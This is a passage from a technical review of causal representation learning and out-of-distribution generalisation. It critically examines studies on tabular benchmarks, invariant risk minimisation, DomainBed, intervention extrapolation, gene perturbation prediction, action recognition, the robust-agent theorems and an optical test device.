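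Algorithms that infer causes from the data did not help either. One of them, PC, output causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. It classified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though this is more plausibly a result.

One simple explanation is that the domains may differ mainly in how often each kind of person appears, while similar people have similar outcomes everywhere. If so, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others, and a good model trained on all the features will come close to it.

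The study tests features that people selected, rather than representations that a model learned. The test is easier in one respect because the model did not have to find the variables in pixels. The results therefore count against the general claim that predicting from causes improves OOD accuracy on ordinary data. They don't show that a learned causal representation is useless, since it could also include the target's effects, and a predictor could then use causes, effects or both.

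### Stable and unstable features

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that Nastl and Hardt's study had not met the theory's assumptions. They used the study's measurements for three of the tasks with the largest gaps to examine how much each feature's link with the target changed between domains. Many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal had the least stable links, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and personal income in a task about public health insurance. Many non-causal features had links that barely changed.

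Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables affected both the features and the target. But an unstable link between a feature and the target does not prove that the feature was mislabelled. The theory requires a stable relation between the target and all its causes taken together, so the link with any single cause can change when the other causes do. The three tasks were also chosen because their gaps were large, so they may not represent the other thirteen.

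Their reply includes a simulation of when causal features should win. A simplified version has one feature of each kind:

$$y = x + s\,r + \text{noise}$$

Here x is the causal feature and r the non-causal one. They are independent of each other and of the noise, and all three have mean 0 and variance 1. The strength s of the non-causal link is 1 in training but may differ in testing. A model trained on both features learns to predict x + r, so its test error is $1 + (s-1)^2$. A model trained on x alone has a test error of $1 + s^2$. The two errors are equal at s = 0.5.

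| Strength of the non-causal link in testing | Error with both features | Error with the causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (link gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (link reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Dropping r helps only if the non-causal link loses more than half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues tested only the two easy cases, s = 1 and s = −1.

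The result in this example depends little on whether the features are causal. The formula generates y partly from r, so r could equally be a second cause whose effect differs between domains. Which predictor does better depends on how stable each feature's link to y is across domains. Causal reasoning can help to predict that stability, but Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that expert judgement about causes is a poor guide to it in this kind of data.

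The two sides disagree less than it may appear. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory and its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such tables. Machlanski and colleagues explain which assumptions probably failed. Neither gives practitioners with similar tables a reason to drop the non-causal features.

### Causes, effects and the cost of extra columns

If causes alone are too few, another option from causal theory is the target's Markov boundary, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. For the cube's position, the boundary could consist of the finger, the sensor and the room temperature, if temperature also affects the sensor. The temperature is useful because it shows how much of a high reading is due to heat. Under standard assumptions, once a model has the boundary, no other column adds information about the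 target.

Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction*, tested how much training on only the Markov boundary helps when data are limited. They generated 3,450 tasks from known causal graphs, with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 samples each, and trained six kinds of model on either all the features or the true boundary. The table shows the median reduction in prediction error from using the boundary.

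| Model | Reduction in error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35 |
| Neural network | 24 |
| TabICL (pretrained on synthetic tables) | 18 |
| TabPFN (pretrained on synthetic tables) | 12 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 4 |
| Lasso | 2 |

The gain comes from estimating fewer weights. For least squares with p columns, n samples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error above the minimum is

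$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n - p - 1}$$

With 1,000 samples, using 400 columns adds 67 per cent of the noise variance to the error, while using a boundary of 40 columns adds only 4 per cent. The Lasso and the decision trees gain little from using the boundary because they already ignore most of the irrelevant columns. Lachapelle and colleagues found the same interaction between predictor and representation in few-shot learning.

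Real users don't know the boundary and have to estimate it, which removed most of the benefit. The researchers tried three estimation algorithms. One finished fewer than a tenth of the tasks with 80 features, and none with 100. The other two reached only 200 features, but the boundary helps most in larger tables. At 200 features, the columns chosen by the Grow-Shrink algorithm improved ridge regression in 98.9 per cent of tasks but TabPFN in only 37.4 per cent.

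The algorithms tended to leave needed columns out of the boundary, which usually does more harm than including unnecessary ones. A missing column can cause error that no amount of data removes, while an unnecessary column adds a little error that shrinks as the data grow.

This result is evidence that causal knowledge can improve sample efficiency, at least when someone supplies the correct graph. The training and test data came from the same distribution, so it is not evidence about OOD generalisation. Like Scherrer and colleagues' simulated graphs, it also supports using effects along with causes. The asymmetry in harm may help explain why keeping every column worked so well for Nastl and Hardt.

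### Invariant risk minimisation

Images don't come with named columns, so a classifier has to find the stable features itself. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses several training domains to do this. It looks for a representation φ on which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every domain:

$$\min_{\phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \phi) \;\text{ for every domain } e$$

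Here $R_e$ is the average loss in domain e. In practice, researchers replace the constraint with a penalty that grows when a small change to the classifier would lower the loss in some domain.

Suppose two laboratories photograph equal numbers of wooden and metal cubes. Bright lighting goes with metal, and dim lighting with wood, in 90 per cent of photographs in one laboratory and 80 per cent in the other. A classifier that uses only brightness should give a bright cube a 0.9 probability of being metal in the first laboratory and 0.8 in the second. No single classifier based on brightness alone can be optimal in both, so the constraint rules out brightness. If surface texture predicts the material in the same way in both laboratories, a representation of texture satisfies the constraint.

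IRM is therefore meant to separate causal features from confounders without a causal graph. But it can detect a spurious correlation only if it differs between the training domains. If lighting matched material in 90 per cent of photographs in both laboratories, IRM could not detect that brightness was a spurious feature.

Evidence that IRM works is mixed even on Colored MNIST, the digit task with misleading colours. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports OOD accuracy of 72 per cent for IRM and 69 per cent for ERM with 500 training images, and 91 and 90 per cent with 2,000. Both gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. The task also differs a lot between papers, and ERM does far worse in Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's version.

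Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four related causal methods on the eight tabular tasks with enough training domains. None outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

### DomainBed and the choice of model

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the best-known test on images, to compare methods under the same conditions. It contained nine algorithms and seven data sets, each with several domains. A model trains on all but one of a data set's domains, for example photographs, paintings and cartoons, and is tested on the remaining one, in this case sketches. Carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matched the state of the art across all the data sets.

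Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. Different settings can give very different accuracies in the test domain, and choosing the one that does best there uses information that a real user would not have. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

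Fumero and colleagues' method beat ERM on several of these data sets, but it also changed the training tasks. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) likewise reports that its method had higher average and worst-domain accuracy than earlier methods. Nastl and Hardt consider that method's results on photographs of wild animals promising. A few such successes do not contradict the overall finding that no method wins consistently.

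That finding may arise because the methods fail to find the stable features, or because the tests don't penalise a model for using unstable ones. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* leans towards the first explanation. It argues that these methods suit data sets in which the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, such as the colours in Colored MNIST or the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and spread over many features, which makes the unstable ones harder to identify.

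### Accuracy on the line

The second explanation starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line. When researchers test many models on the same shift, those that are more accurate on the training distribution are usually more accurate on the new one too. This is surprising if spurious correlations are a serious problem, since relying on them should raise accuracy in training and lower it elsewhere.

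Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks with accuracy on the line cannot test whether a model resists spurious correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Machlanski and colleagues describe an earlier version of the conditions as requiring the spurious correlation to reverse.

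The example with x and r shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose different models predict $x + w r$, where the weight w on the non-causal feature lies between 0 and 1. Their errors are

$$\text{training distribution: } 1 + (1-w)^2, \qquad \text{new distribution: } 1 + (s-w)^2$$

A larger w always improves accuracy on the training distribution. If s is still 1, it improves accuracy equally on the new distribution. If s is zero or negative, every increase in w makes the model worse on the new distribution, so the ranking of the models reverses. If s is between 0 and 1, relying on r helps up to a point and then hurts. If models keep their ranking on a benchmark, its shift has therefore probably not weakened the spurious link enough to give a causal predictor an advantage.

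Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading OOD data sets and found that most of them show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the practical concern with chest X-rays. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show a chest tube, which a doctor inserts after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on similar images but miss the patients who still need a diagnosis. A benchmark where the tubes are just as common would not reveal the problem.

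This argument weakens the evidence against causal methods, since matching ERM on a test without harmful correlations isn't a failure, but it doesn't provide evidence in their favour. The benchmarks came from real differences between hospitals, cameras and artistic styles, and if most of these do little harm to ordinary models, the practical need for causal methods is smaller than their advocates suggest. Keeping only the benchmarks where ERM does badly also risks circularity, because it selects tests that favour the alternatives. Researchers should therefore have a reason other than the accuracy figures to expect a harmful shift.

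### Harmful correlations hidden in the average

A single accuracy figure can also hide groups of images where the ranking of models does reverse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each data set and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of examples on which models with higher training-distribution accuracy did worse. The table shows the largest subset with a clear negative correlation (−0.3 or below).

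| Data set | Task | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Finding or no finding | about three quarters |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comment | about half |
| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals in camera-trap images | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in four artistic styles | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the chest lining or an enlarged central chest area. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the training images more often showed bobcats in daylight and in the centre of the picture.

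An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation may find one by chance. To guard against this, the researchers measured the correlation on models not used in the selection. Random subsets of the same size kept their strong positive correlation, so the pattern is not due to chance.

It is less certain that spurious correlations are the cause. Inconsistent labels could have a similar effect, because a better model would disagree with wrong labels more often. Testing on new models would not reveal this problem. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the examples most models get wrong show almost no correlation, which makes general difficulty or random label noise an unlikely explanation. Systematic differences in how hospitals assign labels could still explain the effect.

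If this interpretation is right, a method that resists spurious correlations could help many patients without changing average performance much. A natural next step would be to compare ERM and IRM on the selected images, though selecting them uses the test labels. The results also suggest that PACS, one of the most popular benchmarks, contains unusually few examples on which such a method could improve performance.

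### Choosing the invariance automatically

IRM's disappointing record could also be due to its constraint, which requires the label's distribution, given the representation, to be the same in every domain. This suits cases where the features cause the label, but in some tasks the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Behnam and Wang (2026) argue in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that different causal structures need different constraints, and that enforcing the wrong one discards useful information.

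Their method, SaCRL, considers three candidates. It measures how far the representation φ is from satisfying each one, giving the violations $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$:

- The representation has the same distribution in every domain among examples with the same label ($V_1$).
- The label has the same distribution in every domain, given the representation ($V_2$).
- The representation has the same overall distribution in every domain ($V_3$).

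Training then minimises

$$\max_e R_e(w \circ \phi) + \lambda \, \mathrm{SoftMin}(V_1, V_2, V_3)$$

The second term is a smooth version of the smallest violation, so the method increasingly enforces whichever constraint is easiest to satisfy. The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the right constraint and still predict well, but must lose predictive information to satisfy a wrong one.

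On simulated data with a known structure, SaCRL usually identified the structure, with an accuracy of at least 95 per cent given 5,000 samples. The table shows the results on three DomainBed data sets, averaged over the held-out domains. The earlier invariance methods are IRM, VREx and CIRCE.

| Data set | ERM (%) | Best earlier invariance method (%) | SaCRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
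| VLCS | 74.3 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| OfficeHome | 56.5 | 56.1 | 59.6 |

SaCRL beat the best alternative by 2.1, 4.2 and 3.1 points, and it was ahead in all twelve held-out domains. The comparison was unfair, however, because Behnam and Wang chose SaCRL's penalty weight λ from four values by accuracy on the test domain, while ERM has no such weight to adjust. In their own simulations, the choice of λ changed accuracy by up to 4.9 points, more than any of the gains in the table. Even the worst choice beat ERM in the simulation where λ mattered most, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the gains, but the photographs would need a similar check.

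The baseline was also weak because all the methods used a pretrained ResNet-18 with fixed weights and trained only a small network on top. This makes the comparison between training objectives cleaner but lowers accuracy. In Fumero and colleagues' tests, ERM with a trained encoder scored 21 points above SaCRL's figures on PACS and 8 points above on OfficeHome, but about a point below on VLCS.

The gain disappeared when Behnam and Wang trained the whole network, with SaCRL scoring 95.0 per cent, ERM 95.1 and IRM 95.2. They tested this only with PACS photographs as the new domain, where there was little room to improve because the network had already learned from millions of ordinary photographs. Sketches would have been more informative, since SaCRL scored only 40.5 per cent on them with the fixed network. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, recommends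 dropping this kind of labelled pretraining and testing on several new domains to measure OOD generalisation more precisely.

On Colored MNIST, SaCRL reached 45.2 per cent accuracy, against 27.2 for ERM and 21.3 for IRM. All three are worse than guessing. CIRCE, which enforces the constraint that Behnam and Wang consider correct for this task, did worst, at 10.3 per cent. Enforcing that constraint was not enough to stop the model from relying on colour.

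It is doubtful whether SaCRL finds causal structure in images. On PACS, it chose the constraint for labels that cause the features when art or sketches were held out for testing, and IRM's constraint when photographs or cartoons were. Any two of these training sets share two of their three domains, and it is hard to see why the causal direction between an object and its picture would depend on which domain was held out. Behnam and Wang's statistical test also rejected all three constraints on every split, and they describe the chosen structure as only the closest match. The gains may therefore come from a flexible penalty on differences between domains, which could help without identifying causal structure.

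## Predicting the effects of unseen interventions

The DomainBed tests did not specify what would change between domains. The case for a causal representation is more direct when the change is a known action, such as a push of a given strength, and the task is to predict what a stronger push would do. Theory shows that recovering the hidden factors can make such predictions possible where ordinary regression fails. However, such predictions don't require a separate coordinate for each factor, and the benefit has so far appeared mainly in simulated data.

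### Actions outside the training range

Suppose a motor pushes the cube with strength A and the cube stops at position Z. A camera takes a photograph X, and a sensor gives a reading Y that depends on where the cube stopped. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, model situations like this as

$$A := \epsilon_A, \quad Z := M_0 A + V, \quad X := g_0(Z), \quad Y := \ell(Z) + U$$

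Actions shift the hidden factors linearly through the matrix $M_0$, while $\ell$ can be nonlinear. V is variation that doesn't depend on the action, such as slipping. It may be related to U, the noise in the outcome, for example if an uneven patch of table affects both the cube and the sensor. The learner observes A, X and Y but not Z, and has to predict the average outcome $\mathbb{E}[Y|do(A=a^*)]$ for an action $a^*$ outside the training range.

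Regressing Y on A, the obvious method, works within the training range, but the data don't determine how the curve continues beyond it. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove this with two models of the above form, in which the training actions lie between 0 and 1. Both models give an average outcome of 1/6 for every training action. For actions between −3 and −2, the average is still 1/6 in one model but 1/12 in the other. Training data on A and Y alone cannot distinguish the two models, however much is collected.

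Data on Z can, because of the variation in V. After a gentle push the cube occasionally slips a long way, so some training photographs show positions that it would usually reach only after a strong push. The learner can estimate $\ell$ at those positions and then use

$$\mathbb{E}[Y|do(A=a^*)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(M_0a^* + V)]$$

For example, let $Z = A + V$ and $Y = Z^2 + U$, where $V$ has mean 0 and variance 1. To predict the effect of a push of 3, the learner adds 3 to each slip in the training data, squares the results and averages them, which gives about 10. The prediction requires a good estimate of $\ell$ around position 3. If $V$ is normal and the training pushes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only about 0.4 per cent of the training photographs show the cube beyond position 3, compared with half of the photographs taken after the new push. The theorem assumes unlimited data, but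 a real learner might have very few examples around this position.

### Why a mixed code is enough

With photographs, the learner first has to recover Z. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that it is enough to recover Z up to an affine map, meaning that the encoder outputs $\phi(X) = HZ + c$ for some invertible matrix H and vector c. Actions still shift this code linearly, and the predictor can compensate for the mixing. A rotated code therefore works as well as the true factors, regardless of its DCI score.

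A code with a separate coordinate for each factor can still fail to predict the effects of unseen interventions. Locatello and colleagues' guarantee for image pairs allows each coordinate to be a nonlinear transformation of its factor, such as the cube's position raised to the third power. The same push then changes the code by different amounts depending on where the cube would have stopped without it. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that identifying the factors up to such transformations is not enough for their task.

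They train an autoencoder with a penalty that enforces linearity. If $W_\phi A + \alpha_\phi$ is the best linear prediction of the code from the action, the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(X) - (W_\phi A + \alpha_\phi) \mid A = a] = 0 \quad \text{for every training action } a$$

In the example above, a code equal to $Z$ has mean $a$, which satisfies the constraint. A code equal to $Z^3$ has mean $a^3 + 3a$, which is not linear in $a$, so the penalty rules it out. The autoencoder's reconstruction loss prevents it from giving every image the same code.

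The constraint recovers the factors up to an affine map under these main conditions:

- The actions vary continuously and can shift every factor independently.
- V can take any value and has a very smooth density.
- The mixing function is smooth, adds no noise, and never gives two states the same image.

After training the encoder, the method subtracts the linear prediction from each code, which leaves an estimate of V. It then fits Y as the sum of a function of the code and a function of this residual. The second function accounts for any link between V and U. To predict the effect of a new action on Y, the method adds the action's effect on the code to each residual and averages the first function over the results.

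The experiments used simulated data, with small random neural networks as mixing functions. In one test the true curve was $\ell(z) = -2z + 10\sin z$. A neural network that predicted Y from A failed outside the training range, while the proposed method was almost perfect when the training actions ran from −1.2 to 1.2 and did less well with narrower ranges. Other tests used 2, 4 and 10 factors, with training actions between −1 and 1 and test actions between −3 and −1. In these, the method's error was far below the network's and close to that of a version that used the true factors.

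These results support the theorem where its assumptions hold, but the comparison network never received the images. Running the same procedure on an ordinary autoencoder's latent code would show how much of the gain depends on recovering the factors. In a separate test, ordinary autoencoders recovered the factors much less accurately.

Nobody can fully verify the assumptions from training data. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest holding out a range of actions and comparing the error on those actions with the error on a random split. A large gap would be a warning that the method doesn't suit the data.

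### Gene perturbations

Biologists face a version of this problem when they know the effects of switching single genes on or off and want to predict the effects of combinations. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer et al., 2025) assumes that each perturbation adds a fixed shift to normally distributed hidden factors, and that the shifts from several perturbations add up. With enough different perturbations, the data determine the factors up to a rotation or reflection. This guarantees correct predictions for any new perturbation that is a linear combination of those in the training data. The guarantee doesn't cover a gene that nobody has perturbed, since even a perfect representation contains no information about the shift that gene would cause.

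In simulations, the method was accurate when its assumptions held and the measurements had little noise. When a new perturbation moved the factors into a region without training data, the predicted code was still right, but the decoder turned it into the wrong measurements. Decoders given the true factors of an image failed in a similar way on new combinations of those factors.

The main test on real data used about 88,600 leukaemia cells and 236 perturbations, of which 131 involved two genes. The researchers trained their method on the single-gene perturbations and a quarter of the two-gene ones, then tested it on half of the two-gene ones. It outperformed earlier deep-learning methods but only matched a linear regression that adds the shifts directly to the gene measurements. This regression is the same additive model without an encoder or decoder, so the comparison isolates the effect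 of the learned representation, which gave no benefit. The researchers suggest that noise may be the reason, because in their simulations the method's advantage over the linear version disappeared at higher noise levels.

Many methods that aim for a full causal representation also assume interventions on every hidden causal variable. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that most identifiability results require this, while real experiments perturb only a small subset of genes.

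### Naming an action from its effect

*Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark with more realistic images. A model is given images of a scene before and after an action, such as opening a drawer, and has to name the action. It therefore infers an intervention from its effect rather than predicting the effect. One of its two datasets has 100,000 image pairs from simulated homes, with seven types of action and 24 types of object. The other has 2,632 pairs from real kitchen videos, where the camera moves and hands often hide objects. The test images contain either new combinations of familiar actions and objects or entirely new objects.

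An ordinary network trained on simulated images of single objects named 96 per cent of actions correctly for combinations of object and action it had seen in training, but only 36 per cent for new combinations. A second classifier could identify the object from the network's representation of the action with about 87 per cent accuracy, so the network had probably used the object as a clue to the action.

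Liu and colleagues tried two penalties. The first discourages the action code from containing information about the object, which requires object labels. The second discourages changes in the parts of the image code that the action should not affect, which requires labels for what each action affects. Accuracy on new combinations rose to 41 per cent with the first and 47 per cent with the second, but results varied a lot between runs. If the ten runs are treated as independent, the larger gain is only about 1.6 standard errors.

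The table compares accuracy on new objects when the researchers supplied the structure and when a model had to learn it. Slot Attention divides an image into regions and gives each its own code, and GroupViT does something similar after training on a large amount of internet data.

| Images | Model | Familiar objects (%) | New objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one object | Ordinary network | 94 | 48 |
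| Simulated, one object | Supplied: which parts of the code each action affects | 94 | 54 |
| Simulated, many objects | Ordinary network | 83 | 30 |
| Simulated, many objects | Supplied: outline of the object acted on | 90 | 42 |
| Simulated, many objects | Learned: Slot Attention, regions matched between images | 66 | 21 |
| Real kitchens | Ordinary network | 42 | 17 |
| Real kitchens | CLIP | 45 | 24 |
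| Real kitchens | GroupViT, regions averaged | 47 | 24 |
| Real kitchens | Learned: GroupViT, regions matched between images | 52 | 27 |

Supplying the object structure helped, but Slot Attention did worse than using no object structure. The training procedure may explain part of this deficit, because Liu and colleagues kept the slot encoder fixed but continued to train the ordinary network. Matching the regions between images worked better than averaging them, which gave 15 per cent on new objects.

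The supplied outline also identifies which object changed, which a model would still have to work out even with a perfect representation of each object. In the kitchen images, most of the improvement over the ordinary network came with large-scale pretraining, and matching regions added only three points.

### Subtracting one image's code from the other's

Two years later, a simpler method produced much larger gains on this benchmark. Liu and colleagues' ordinary network passes the codes of both images to the classifier. Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, pass on only the difference:

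$$\delta = \phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)$$

Here x is the image before the action and $\tilde{x}$ is the image after it. Ideally, everything that stays the same cancels in the difference, including the identity of the object. The method adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the differences for the same action on different objects, and a sparsity penalty, which favours differences in few coordinates.

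With a pretrained vision transformer, accuracy on single objects was 91 to 95 per cent for new combinations, depending on the pretraining method. The best earlier result was 47 per cent. The table shows how much each component contributed on new objects.

| What the classifier receives and how it trains | New objects (%) |
|---|---|
| Codes of both images, ordinary loss | 47 |
| Difference only, ordinary loss | 67 |
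| Difference, with sparsity penalty | 68 |
| Difference, with contrastive loss | 73 |
| Difference, with both | 75 |

Subtraction therefore accounts for 20 of the 28 points. It works without one coordinate per factor, because if the code is any linear mixture of the factors, $\phi(x) = Hz + c$, the difference is $H(\tilde{z} - z)$ and unchanged factors still cancel. The same affine condition was sufficient for extrapolating to new actions. Of the method's components, the sparsity penalty most directly favours separate coordinates, and removing it from the full method reduced performance by only two points.

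Accuracy also depended on the encoder. With ResNet-18, which Liu and colleagues had used, subtraction reached only 45 per cent on new objects, slightly less than their ordinary network. In simulated scenes with many objects, a version that compares small patches of the two images scored between 30 and 48 per cent, depending on the pretrained encoder. The best of these scores was higher than the 42 per cent reached by the model with the supplied outline, though that model used the weaker ResNet-18. On the kitchen images, the best accuracy on new objects rose from 27 to 34 per cent, which Alimisis and Diou consider too low for practical use.

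They also report that opposite actions, such as opening and closing, have exactly opposite codes, and say the model learned this without supervision. Subtraction largely guarantees it, however, since swapping the two images reverses the sign of the difference.

### Whether a robust agent must have a causal model

These experiments test whether causal structure improves robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a converse result, that an agent robust to enough shifts must have learned a causal model. Their agent makes one decision to maximise a utility, and its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as holding the cube in one place or moving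 it ten centimetres to the left. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

If the agent has no regret under any of these shifts, its decisions are enough to infer the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. This holds for almost all tasks in which the decision doesn't alter the environment and some shift changes the best decision. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a LessWrong post, gives the intuition that an agent can only control the utility despite disturbances if it knows how the utility's direct causes affect it, how other variables affect those causes, and so on.

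The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the cube is on the left or the right. Someone sets the finger to the right with probability q and otherwise places the cube on the left. When the finger is set to the right, the cube ends up on the right with probability p, so the overall probability of "right" is qp. The best guess switches at qp = 1/2, so an observer who sees the agent switch at q = 0.625 can infer that p = 0.8. Similar tests with the finger on the left would show whether the finger affects the cube.

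An agent with regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer would estimate p to be between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, Richens and Everitt show that errors in the recovered probabilities grow linearly with regret when regret is small, and that weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph.

They describe the theorem as a theoretical justification for causal representation learning, but it gives little reason to think that training for causal representations is the best way to obtain a robust agent. In the theorem, an agent has "learned a causal model" if someone could work out the model from the agent's decisions under every shift. The guessing agent could store the threshold 0.625 without representing the finger or the cube separately, and a network whose code thoroughly mixes the variables could satisfy the theorem too.

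The theorem also holds regardless of how the agent was trained. If ordinary training on varied data produced an agent with low regret, that agent would have a causal model in this sense too. The proof doesn't compare how much data different methods need, so it isn't evidence about sample efficiency. Richens and Everitt warn that a simple reward signal may not be enough to learn such a model, and they leave open whether current training methods are sufficient.

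The result also limits causal methods. Data from a single domain generally can't reveal the causal direction, so the theorem implies that no algorithm, including those designed to find causal representations, can use such data alone to guarantee low regret under all the shifts. Extra assumptions or data from other domains might resolve the ambiguity, but they could also help an ordinary learner.

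Most applications require much less than robustness to every local intervention on every variable. Nastl and Hardt's results are compatible with the theorem because their domains differed in far fewer ways than the theorem assumes. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model.

Later work has addressed some of the restrictions. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a follow-up, considers decisions that alter the environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which cites that follow-up, develops a planning method for agents that don't know which shift has occurred. The agent tracks how likely each combination of state and shift is, and some standard planning techniques still apply. The method starts from a causal model, so it doesn't address how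 to learn one from images.

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) considers new goals instead of new environments. It proves that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and that this model must be more accurate for more complex goals. Another version of the paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that an agent that considers only immediate outcomes can behave optimally without learning the environment's transition probabilities. It suggests that different abilities, such as coping with new environments or new goals, require different amounts of causal knowledge.

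## Whether current methods recover the causal factors of a real optical system

If a model trained with a causal method does well under new conditions but its representation still mixes the causal factors, something else produced the gain, such as extra data or a better training objective. Checking this requires data with known factors. Researchers have mostly used simulated data, which they often generate to fit the method they are testing. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods on a real optical device, and none consistently recovered its five factors. Methods tested on detailed computer-generated scenes have also done poorly. According to recent theory, learning the representation can also take a lot of data, which matters for any claim of sample efficiency.

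### A light tunnel with five controls

The device is a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarising filters. A computer sets the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the filters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. These five settings are the causal factors. Other sensors measure the current the lamp draws, the angle of each filter and the light at three positions.

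The physics is simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the LED settings, except where the camera is overexposed. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0$$

where $\beta_0$ allows for the light that leaks through even when the filters are crossed. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filter frames form a ring at the edge of the picture that reveals each angle separately. The images therefore contain enough information to recover all five settings. As a check, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 labelled images, and it explained 97.6 per cent of the variation in the settings of new images.

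The researchers chose the causal relations between the settings, so the experiment tests methods on a real mixing function but not on a real causal system. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add noise, so the same settings give slightly different images each time. The filter angles also change the relative strength of these two sources of noise, so adding independent noise to each pixel isn't enough to model it.

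Gamella and colleagues built a simulator to find out why a method fails. It always produces the same output from the same settings, computing sensor readings from physical formulas and generating images with a small neural network trained on about 109,000 real ones. If a method also fails on the simulated images, real-world noise can't be the whole explanation.

### Three methods on real and simulated data

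The researchers tested one method from each of three families. The contrastive method learns by distinguishing images taken under interventions from ordinary ones. It received 10,000 ordinary images and, for each of the five controls, another 10,000 taken after the researchers shifted that control's average value. The time-series method, CITRIS, received a sequence of 80,000 steps in which the controls' settings influenced one another over time, with labels showing which control, if any, the researchers had intervened on at each step. The table gives averages over five training runs. $R^2$ is the share of a factor's variance that a predictor can explain from part of the code.

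| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC (1 is best) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph (0 is best) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average $R^2$ for the matching factor (1 is best) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest $R^2$ for a wrong factor (0 is best) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

On real images, the contrastive method failed to recover the factors and produced a very different graph in each run. None of the 54 settings the researchers tried raised its average recovery score (MCC) above 0.36. It did much better on simulated images, with an MCC of 0.891, but the graph still had one misplaced or reversed arrow, which counts as two errors. That score also doesn't guarantee that the factors are cleanly separated, since a code that mixes them can score as high.

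The multiview method, from the third family, compares different kinds of measurement of the same scene and keeps the information they share. The camera image depends on all five settings, while the lamp's current and the first two light sensors depend only on the colours. Comparing these two sets of measurements should therefore isolate the colours, and the method consistently recovered them. Comparing the image with the reading from a filter's angle sensor should isolate that filter's angle, but the method failed to do this on both real and simulated data.

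The failure is surprising because the sensor reading is almost exactly a linear function of the angle. The sensor encoder learned the angle, but the image encoder did not, even though the same network recovered the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993 when trained with labels. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the angles may be hard to recover without labels because they affect the image indirectly, whereas colour has its own red, green and blue channels. They present this as a guess made after seeing the results.

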